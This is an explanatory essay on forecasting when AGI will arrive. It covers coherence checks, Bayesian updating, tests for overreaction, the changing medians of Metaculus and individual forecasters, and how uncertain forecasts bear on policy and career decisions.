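A numerical example makes Ord's second premise more convincing. Suppose you give AGI by 2032 an 80% chance and an equally informed person gives it 10%. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives 45%. To end up at 75%, you would have to give your own forecast about 93% of the weight, which is hard to justify if the other person has been right as often as you have.

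Some forecasters adjust their forecasts less in response to other experts' views. One who replied to Ord gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. They said that deferring to other experts widened their distribution a little and made the median later, but also raised the chance of very early dates. They thought the arguments for their view were good, but conceded that they weren't clear-cut and that there was no consensus. Staying close to one's own view is reasonable for a person with a good record on similar questions, but a newcomer who does so is relying mostly on their own untested judgment of the arguments.

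The third premise supports wide forecasts, but combining it with the second can count the same uncertainty twice. If experts have already widened their forecasts to account for one another's views, averaging those forecasts widens the result again.

A wide distribution is also less accurate than a narrower one if the narrower view is right. A narrower forecast might give 40% by 2030, 90% by 2040 and 97% by 2060. The numbers below are the average Brier scores over those three dates for that forecast and for the combined forecast from the table of four sources.

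| AGI arrives | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| In 2034 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| After 2060 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

The narrow forecast scores better if AGI arrives in 2034, but it scores worse by a much larger margin if AGI arrives after 2060. If these were the only two possibilities, the narrow forecast would have the better expected score only for someone at least 85% sure of 2034.

Ord's argument therefore works well against anyone who is nearly certain of a five-year window, but it is much less useful for deciding where the median should be. Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, is wide, but its median is eight years earlier than Ord's.

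### Checks for coherence

Writing down the chances by 2030, 2040 and 2060 side by side exposes many mistakes. They must never fall as the date gets later, and the gaps between them should also make sense. If a is the chance by the start of a period and b is the chance by its end, the chance of arrival during the period, given that AGI hasn't come before it, is (b − a) / (1 − a). The combined forecast from the four sources gives:

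| Period | Chance if AGI hasn't come earlier | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 23% | 6.3% |
| 2031–2040 | 39% | 4.8% |
| 2041–2060 | 34% | 2.1% |
| 2061–2100 | 39% | 1.2% |

The yearly chance falls over time, which is reasonable here because a long wait would suggest that the sources with early dates were wrong. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and 25% by 2040 is making a much stronger claim, perhaps without noticing, that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, it has only a 6% chance of arriving in the following ten years. They need a reason to expect progress to nearly stop, such as a limit on computing power.

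The same check helps in reading other people's forecasts. Brendan Halstead's adjusted figures for the Automated Coder were 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These imply that if it hasn't arrived by January 2030, it has a 50% chance of arriving in the next five years. His unadjusted figures of 70% and nearly 90% imply a chance of about two in three.

Three other comparisons take a few minutes:

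- A more demanding milestone can't be more likely by the same date. If AGI by definition includes everything an Automated Coder can do, its chance by 2035 must be no higher.
- The overall chance must lie between the chance if governments slow AI down and the chance if they don't.
- The chance that AGI will arrive by 2040 and the chance that it won't must add up to 100%, even when the forecaster estimates them on different days.

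## Updating the forecast as evidence arrives

A forecaster who has given a probability to every date will soon have reason to change some of those probabilities. During 2026, METR's time horizon rose from about 12 hours to about a working week, and some well-known forecasters moved their dates for AGI by more than a year. Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Some results that follow from it also let forecasters check, from a record of their past probabilities, whether they tend to change their minds too much or too little.

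### Bayes' rule

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress over the next few years could be slow, medium or fast. For each case, she estimates the chance that an AI will organise a wedding for 100 guests on its own by the end of 2027, and then an AI does it.

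| Progress | Credence before | Likelihood | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Medium | 45% | 25% | 11.25% | 44.6% |
| Fast | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 49.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 25.25% | 100% |

Each new credence is the old credence times the likelihood, divided by the total of these products. Her credence in fast progress doubles to about 50%, and in slow progress it falls to about 6%. Her credence in medium progress stays at about 45%, because the wedding's likelihood under medium progress, 25%, almost equals the overall chance she had given it.

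If she gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance under slow progress, 30% under medium and 70% under fast, her overall estimate now rises from about 33% to 48%. If 2027 had ended without such a wedding, it would have fallen to 27% instead.

Only the differences between the likelihoods matter. If a result was 90% likely under all three hypotheses, it should change nothing, however impressive it looks. It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI organises a conference a month after the wedding. An AI that can organise a wedding can very probably organise a conference, whichever hypothesis is true, so the new likelihoods should all be close to 100% and the credences should hardly move. Reusing the likelihoods from the wedding would mistakenly raise the credence in fast progress to 68%.

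### When nothing happens

Time passing without AGI is also evidence. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, and it doesn't arrive. The remaining 80% now covers all the possibilities, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 60% chance (20% plus half of 80%). In general, if a period with probability p passes without the event, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of (1 + p) / 2.

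Time passing without AGI can move a forecast's median date a long way. The forecast that combined four sources gave a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and had a median of about 2039. If 2030 ends without AGI and nothing else has changed, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 61.5% chance, which is about 2051. Four years of waiting would move the median twelve years later because the probability is spread thinly over the later decades.

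In practice, something else has always changed as well. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the site once expected a "weakly general" AI in January 2026. A later forecast, under Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), gave a 25% chance by the end of December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. Once 2025 had ended without such a system, the rule for non-arrival would by itself have moved the median to late 2028. In October 2026 the median was September 2027, only four months later than in the earlier forecast. We can't tell from the medians whether signs of faster progress offset most of the delay or many forecasters forgot to allow for the time that had passed.

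### Why the average expected change is zero

Before learning whether E is true, a person's credence in a fixed event A must satisfy

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two credences the person might hold next, weighted by how likely each is. In the wedding example, 0.2525 × 48% + 0.7475 × 27% comes back to about 33%. If the average were higher than today's number, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise that number.

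The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people can sometimes predict the direction in which they will update without breaking this rule, though many assume they can't. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their credence will rise. It will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points.

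His other example, which he credits to Katja Grace, is a passenger on a river boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Before reaching that point, the passenger puts the risk of death at 8%. There is an 80% chance that no sign will appear and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign will appear and the risk will fall to zero. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe may be in the same position, and can expect to become slightly more worried as AGI approaches.

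A person should never give more than a 50% chance to their credence later doubling, or more than a 10% chance to it rising tenfold. Suppose a credence is now p, and the chance that it will one day reach 2p is q. The average future credence is then at least q × 2p. This average must equal p, so q can be at most one half. Similarly, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance should think it at most 20% likely that they will ever give it 50%.

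Carlsmith tried to explain why people who had expected AI to improve still became much more alarmed each time it did. He thinks that they, like him, had accepted the improvement in the abstract but hadn't felt what it would mean. In a report on the risk of catastrophe from AI, he gave a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause one would exist by then. Those figures implied that if such AI did exist, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding disaster. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

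Forecasters of AGI can apply the same check to dates. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance. They also think there is a 60% chance that AI will reliably do a month's programming within two years, and they know that seeing this would raise their estimate to 40%. That possibility alone contributes 0.6 × 40% = 24%, so either the 10% is too low or the 40% is too high. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have more data, but he makes an exception for known biases. For example, someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today because they expect to panic on the plane.

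He also warns against using the rule to defend an old forecast. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable should say "oops" and switch to 10%, even though last year's forecast implied that such a large change was very unlikely.

### Why a median date behaves differently

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2040", but not to a median date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI will come in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will come in 2060, and will find out next year which is right. Today's median is 2030. Next year it will either stay there or move to 2060, so its expected value is 2042. The forecaster is still coherent, because the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 60% now and will become either 100% or 0%, with an expected value of 60%.

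A forecaster whose median keeps moving later, or whose uncertainty grows, hasn't necessarily made a mistake. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether a year of data should narrow the group's forecast, one of the blog's authors replied that it should on average. But if the data pointed to a later date, the forecast could widen, because the probability would be spread over more years.

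### Augenblick and Rabin's test

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the zero-average rule into a test that needs only a list of someone's past credences. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty is the first value minus the last.

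For a person who updates correctly, movement and reduction are equal on average. For a single step from p to p′, movement minus reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The factor (2p − 1) is known before the step and (p − p′) averages zero, so the product also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the question of whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
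|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. Any other way of learning the answer gives the same average, whether the news arrives all at once or in many small pieces.

To run the test on a log of forecasts, a person adds up the movement on all the questions and divides by the total reduction in uncertainty. Here is an invented log of three questions that have been settled:

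| Question | Credences | Movement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a named test | 40%, 60%, 55%, then yes | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| A licensing law passes | 30%, 60%, 20%, then no | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| A company's revenue doubles | 60%, 85%, 45%, 80%, then yes | 0.385 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The ratio is 1.33, so this person's credences moved a third more than they should have on average. A ratio above 1 suggests overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence, while one below 1 suggests reacting too little or favouring evidence that confirms an existing view. Three questions are too few to draw a conclusion, though. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when total movement is at least 3, which takes about 12 settled questions that began at 50%, or 33 that began at 10%.

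Random changes of mood also raise the ratio. If each recorded credence contains an independent error with a standard deviation of five points, every new entry adds about 0.005 to the movement, and fifty entries add as much as the total expected from a question that starts at 50%. Such errors are common in forecasts of AI. A forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April update first placed their own medians between those of two of its authors, then corrected this after thinking more carefully and admitted that their views weren't very stable.

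Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved 20% too much. This seemed to be a lasting trait, since people whose credences moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move theirs too much in the second half. Prices on a sports betting exchange moved only about 5% too much. The test also detects an error that calibration misses, which is judging only by the latest piece of news. A person who does this can be perfectly calibrated, but their credences will swing back and forth without settling.

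People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If it also holds for AI, people who follow the news every day will change their minds too often but still be slow to accept a large change.

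The test can't be applied directly to dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for a perfectly rational person if we don't know how uncertain that person was. When the uncertainty is known, the expected sum of the squared changes in the mean date equals the expected fall in the variance. Someone who is sure that AGI will come, and whose distribution has a standard deviation of ten years, should therefore expect the squared changes to total about 100 by the time AGI arrives, which is equivalent to eleven shifts of three years each. Changes of a year or two are normal for a person that uncertain.

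### Metaculus, from fifty years to four

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away within four years. By February 2026 the median forecast was 2033, compared with 2031 a year earlier. A copy of the Metaculus page kept by the Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 in mid-March, and by October the median was November 2030.

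The long fall in the forecasters' median date looks like a slow reaction to evidence. Suppose that in 2020 they gave general AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2035, which would be high for a median around 2070. The October 2026 forecast implies a chance of roughly 70%. By Carlsmith's limit, a rise that large should have had at most about a one-in-five chance of happening. Either the forecasters met an unusually long run of surprises, or they gave too little weight to what people already knew in 2020, such as the scaling laws for language models.

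Surveys of AI researchers show the same pattern. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they moved the date to 2025, which was a step in the right direction but still too late, since AI could arguably do it already.

The changes since 2025 are less likely to be the result of slow reaction. A year without AGI explains some of the move to 2033, and the return to 2030 came during a year of striking results. The range has also narrowed. An earlier Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2032 had a middle half running from November 2027 to December 2041, a span of 14 years. In October 2026, the middle half on Metaculus spanned about eight and a half years. Real information narrows a forecast on average, but there is no reason to expect a change of mood to do so. However, different people may have answered at different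 times, so the series doesn't show how any one person updated.

### The AI Futures Project's changing medians

Following individual forecasters over time avoids that problem. The AI Futures Project has published the median dates for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave over several years. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

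| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

The oldest figures are rough, because the group inferred Kokotajlo's first two from the chance he gave to 2040, and his November 2020 figure refers to a "point of no return" rather than to AGI. His median moved about 20 years earlier between 2018 and early 2020, and another 20 during 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. His later medians have stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. The squared changes between them add up to about 11, much less than someone with such a wide distribution could expect before AGI arrives.

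Lifland took much longer to reach similar dates. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036, and in July 2022 about 20%. By the end of 2024 his median for AGI was 2032, which puts his chance for 2036 above 50%. The two milestones differ somewhat, but a fivefold rise in three years again suggests that the starting figure was too low. According to his notes, he was discounting short timelines in 2021 because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. In 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two well-known benchmarks. He attributed his move to 2035 in mid-2024 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which may not have been evidence.

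Both men changed their forecasts to later dates in 2025, but for somewhat different reasons. Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2035 mainly because the group found errors in its old model and built a new one. He was correcting his own reasoning, not overreacting or responding to events. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February because Lifland persuaded him with an argument, though he suspected he was more willing to accept it because the gains from training ever larger models had slowed. By November he was saying that events were running somewhat behind *AI 2027*.

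In April 2026 both moved earlier again. The group's reasons included three newly tested models, a faster doubling time for METR's horizon, and the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February. Most of this was new information. The least solid part of the update was Kokotajlo's decision to reduce the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that decision brings his date forward by about six months, a third of his total change. It could easily have been an overreaction, but events since then have given him no reason to reverse it. The group's next update, in August, moved its dates slightly earlier. In November it wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately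 slows development.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts about fifteen forecasters' medians at four dates between 2023 and April 2026.

### The swing in mood of late 2025

Between October 2025 and early 2026, opinion about AI changed much faster than AI did. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how in October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work. Many people considered GPT-5 a failure. Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and tens of thousands of others were praising the new agents. Wiblin had just researched a video on why timelines were getting longer, but opinion had shifted by the time he published it.

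According to Wiblin, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, began rising two to three times as fast in September 2024 and kept that pace until at least mid-2026. GPT-5, which was supposedly a failure, was exactly on the trend. Anyone who based their timeline on the index therefore had little reason to lengthen it in October or shorten it in January, and those who did both were probably overreacting.

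A steady improvement in reliability can produce a sudden change in usefulness. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it finishes a hundred-step job only 13% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.5%, 61%. At some point, handing a job to the agent becomes quicker than doing it yourself. Nobody knew beforehand when AI would reach that point, so forecasters of AI's economic effects had good reason to update when it did.

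The news should have most affected the forecasts of people who had argued that agents would remain useless until someone invented a new kind of AI, such as one that keeps learning on the job. Wiblin could find no progress on that or any other supposed obstacle, yet agents became useful through more computing power and more training. That result was unlikely if the argument was right and fairly likely if it was wrong, so it should have made the argument's supporters considerably less confident in it.

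### Rescaling a scenario

Kokotajlo also uses a method that doesn't require likelihoods. He writes a detailed story of how he expects the coming years to go, and later checks whether events are following it. If they are, he estimates how fast and adjusts the remaining dates to match.

Suppose a scenario puts a milestone 24 months after its start, and after 12 months the world has reached what the scenario described for month nine. Events are moving at 9/12, or 75%, of the scenario's pace, so the milestone should come after 24 / 0.75 = 32 months. The same calculation converts the pace of events relative to *AI 2027* into calendar dates. At 75% of that scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

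A scenario commits its author to intermediate steps as well as a final date, so errors show up early. But a single average pace hides differences between measures. Revenue ran ahead of *AI 2027* while public concern hardly moved, and the average depends on which measures go into it. The method also assumes that the pace so far will continue, although everything in the scenario after early 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development. The early steps could have been about as likely in a world where that never happens, so keeping roughly to schedule would be only weak evidence for the later ones.

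Not every departure from a scenario counts against it. Lifland told AXRP that the group tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments, but had to fill in details that it considered improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AI develops. If AI turns out to have other goals, that will be very little evidence about whether the scenario's dates are right.

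### Why Cotra didn't rescale

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra also saw AI reaching milestones earlier than she had forecast. She didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for much larger events, such as AI becoming more valuable to a leading AI company than its entire human technical staff, because she had picked the early milestones partly for being easy to specify. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she was still considering what the early results implied. Several people she respects had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably a little too bullish.

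Bayes' rule supports her caution. Suppose she gave one of the larger events a 10% chance, and that the early successes were 60% likely if it was coming and 50% likely if it wasn't. Her odds should rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9, which is a chance of just under 12%. Doubling her forecast to 20% would be justified only if the early successes were more than twice as likely if the event was coming as if it wasn't.

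Cotra and Kokotajlo can both be right. Rescaling makes more sense when the milestones are steps toward the target, as better coding is toward an Automated Coder, than when the forecaster chose them for convenience. After scoring the forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI didn't think forecasters as a group should update much, but noted that individuals might need to because they had held different beliefs. Someone who expects AGI late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly should choose an earlier date when the scores rise quickly. Someone who thinks benchmarks have little to do with AGI can keep the same date, but should be able to name another result that would change it.

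### Keeping a log

All of these checks need a written record, because people misremember what they used to think. A spreadsheet is enough. Each entry should have a date, the exact wording of the question, the chance of the milestone by two or three fixed years, and the reason for any change. Fixed years matter because a log of medians can't be tested. Here are some invented entries for AGI by the end of 2035:

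| Date | Chance | Reason for the change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 33% | First entry | |
| March 2027 | 33% | No signpost settled | |
| June 2027 | 30% | Had counted one trend twice | Correction |
| September 2027 | 45% | An AI organised a wedding | New evidence |

The last column shows whether each change came from new evidence, a correction, the passing of time or other people's opinions. A forecaster whose changes come mostly from other people's opinions is following the general mood about AI. A forecaster who makes many corrections in the same direction should look for the mistake causing them.

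Signposts are observable events that the forecaster chooses in advance, with a likelihood for each under slow, medium and fast progress. These are examples for the end of 2027, again with invented numbers:

| Signpost | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon passes a working month | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| OpenAI's agents complete 70% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 10% | 40% | 75% |
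| AI organises a wedding for 100 guests | 5% | 25% | 50% |

Writing the likelihoods down beforehand stops the forecaster from deciding afterwards that they had expected a surprising result. The forecaster should drop any signpost with nearly the same likelihood in every column, even if it would make headlines. The first two signposts in the table overlap, so once one has happened, the forecaster should raise the likelihoods for the other before using it.

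AI forecasters can give a second opinion on whether a signpost will be reached. Astral Codex Ten says this once meant paying a team of superforecasters thousands of dollars and waiting weeks. AI forecasters are less reliable for filling in the columns, because each number there is conditional on a kind of progress. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago.

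Regular reviews protect against overreacting to each day's news. Every three months is reasonable, and the AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts that often, though the AI Futures Project's list of posts shows a gap from April to August 2026. At each review, the forecaster can work in this order:

1. Remove the probability given to the months that have passed, and rescale the rest.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to any signposts that have been settled.
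3. Look for strong evidence that no signpost covered, and estimate how likely it was under each hypothesis.
4. Consider whether other people's forecasts have changed, and whether they were reacting to the same evidence.
5. Imagine that the next year goes as expected. If the credence would then be much higher or lower, find out why it isn't already.

Between reviews, it's better to write news down without changing any numbers, unless it settles a signpost.

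Once a year, the forecaster should calculate a Brier score for the settled signposts and run Augenblick and Rabin's test on the whole log. Ten signposts a year that start at around 30% should produce total movement of about 2.1 a year, so the test becomes usable during the second year. The AGI forecast itself will add very little, because a single question contributes at most 0.25 in total on average, even if it takes forty years to settle.

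## Using an uncertain forecast in decisions

Someone can keep a careful log of their AGI forecast for twenty years and still not learn whether it was any good. In the meantime, they have to choose a career, and governments have to pass budgets and laws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments shouldn't base policy on such uncertain numbers. Their critics reply that anyone who makes a decision relies on some probability, even if they never write it down.

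### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough for setting prices. There is no comparable set of past cases for human extinction by AI. People have tried using extinct animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn from either whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep it under control.

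Astronomers can estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact will happen because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

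A good record on other questions can't show whose estimate to trust, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to reliably show which is better. If they answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 80,000, which is still far more than anyone will answer.

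Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion applies only to public policy, and they don't object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts. A government that restricts what people may do, however, owes them reasons they could accept, which an unexplained number doesn't provide.

### How much of this applies to dates

The objection is weaker against forecasts of what AI will be able to do. These forecasts can draw on measured trends, and intermediate results come in every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call forecasts of AI milestones more achievable and meaningful, and they accept that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. Most people's probabilities for AGI by a given year are also well above zero, which makes errors easier to detect. If one forecaster keeps saying 60% when the right probability is 40%, a forecaster who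 says 40% has a 95% chance of scoring better after about 65 questions.

There is still no accepted theory to tell us what score on which test would amount to AGI. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

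Forecasts of dates also differ proportionally less than forecasts of extinction. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of a similar milestone by January 2037 at 76%, nearly four times as high. In the tournament, the high estimates of extinction risk were at least a hundred times the low ones.

### What a decision assumes

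Whether a fourfold disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if AGI arrives by a certain date. It is worth paying for if the probability of arrival by then is above C / L.

For example, a retraining programme might cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of losses if AGI arrives within about ten years. The programme is worthwhile if the probability of AGI in that time is above 5%, so someone who accepts the LEAP experts' 20% and someone who accepts Kokotajlo's 76% should both support it. If it cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and only the second person should support it.

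A minister who refuses to use probabilities still has to approve or reject the programme. Rejecting the cheaper version on cost grounds makes sense only if the chance is below 5%, so a minister who does this has in effect assumed that it is. Toby Ord compares this with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as normal because the experts also think it may not erupt.

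Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Commenting on their essay, Englander asked how they can be confident of that if the risk is as uncertain as they say. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one. A minister who follows it may fail to act on a real danger because nobody can prove it in time.

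*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) adds that numerical forecasts let the public see who has been right about AI, and that they work well alongside scenarios. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has an interest in promoting such forecasts. But an adviser who says only that AGI "could come soon" can never be proved wrong, so a minister can't tell whether another adviser is better.

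The threshold calculation has its own weakness, because the cost and the loss may be as uncertain as the probability. It works well for an insurance policy or a savings plan, but badly for a ban on some kind of AI, where people disagree about whether the ban would make the world safer or more dangerous.

### Planning for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They don't expect experts to agree on the risks, so they want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. They call their overall strategy resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict.

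Most of their proposals should help whatever happens with AI. These include technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, and support for a free press. But they also want to promote competition and openly released models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting both cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely to arrive before governments can react, so it still depends on a judgement about dates. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that judgement and argues that advanced AI won't be slow to spread once it exists.

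In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor ask why governments have done so little to build resilience. That requires legislators to approve funding and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They think restrictions would gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up with the best ones. They would rather spend money helping hospitals, schools and power grids defend their computers.

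Such defences are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives. But they take years to build, so a government still needs a rough idea of the date to decide what to do first. If advanced AI may be only two years away, the government should probably protect the most exposed hospitals with existing tools. With fifteen years, it could replace those hospitals' old systems.

*Radical Optionality*, a proposal promoted by LawAI, an institute for law and AI, needs even less precision. It proposes that governments build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. Its only assumption about dates is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Almost every forecaster whose dates fall within the LEAP panel's range or earlier would accept that, so the debate over the median forecast hardly affects the case for the proposal.

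### A book that takes five years

Individuals deciding what to work on don't have to justify their probabilities to the public. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) considers whether to write another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to act on it. He had thought it was too late to start one.

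Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If a book that takes five years to pay off would be worth nothing in that case and its full value otherwise, its expected value is about 80% of what it would be if AI were not a concern. Under the same assumption, the expected value of a project that takes T years to pay off is multiplied by 1 − F(T), where F(T) is the chance that transformative AI arrives within T years.

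A shorter timeline changes this less than one might expect. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast put the median four years away, so by his estimate the book would keep a little under half its value. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's value matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

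Ord also thinks people give too much weight to regret. Someone who spends four years on a book that AI makes pointless will feel foolish, but the decision may still have been right given what they knew. His own examples may be too encouraging. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Most new organisations don't grow like that, so a realistic estimate of a long project's value has to account for the likelihood of failure.

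### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but thinks most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early. He argues that the same effort makes more difference if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. He also gives early dates a high probability, and puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years at 50%.

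Suppose work aimed at early arrival is useful only if AI comes within five years, and work aimed at later arrival is useful only if it doesn't. The table gives the expected value of each kind of work, on a scale where work aimed at later arrival is worth 1 if it proves useful.

| Chance of AI within five years | Early work, equal leverage | Early work, three times the leverage | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
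| 20% (Ord) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With a leverage of 3, early work is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above 25%. For a leverage of L, the threshold is 1 / (1 + L). Ord's 20% is just below 25%, so a small change in the assumptions would reverse the result. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late. If early work kept 30% of the value of later work in that case, its total at Ord's 20% would rise from 0.6 to 0.84, slightly more than the 0.8 for later work.

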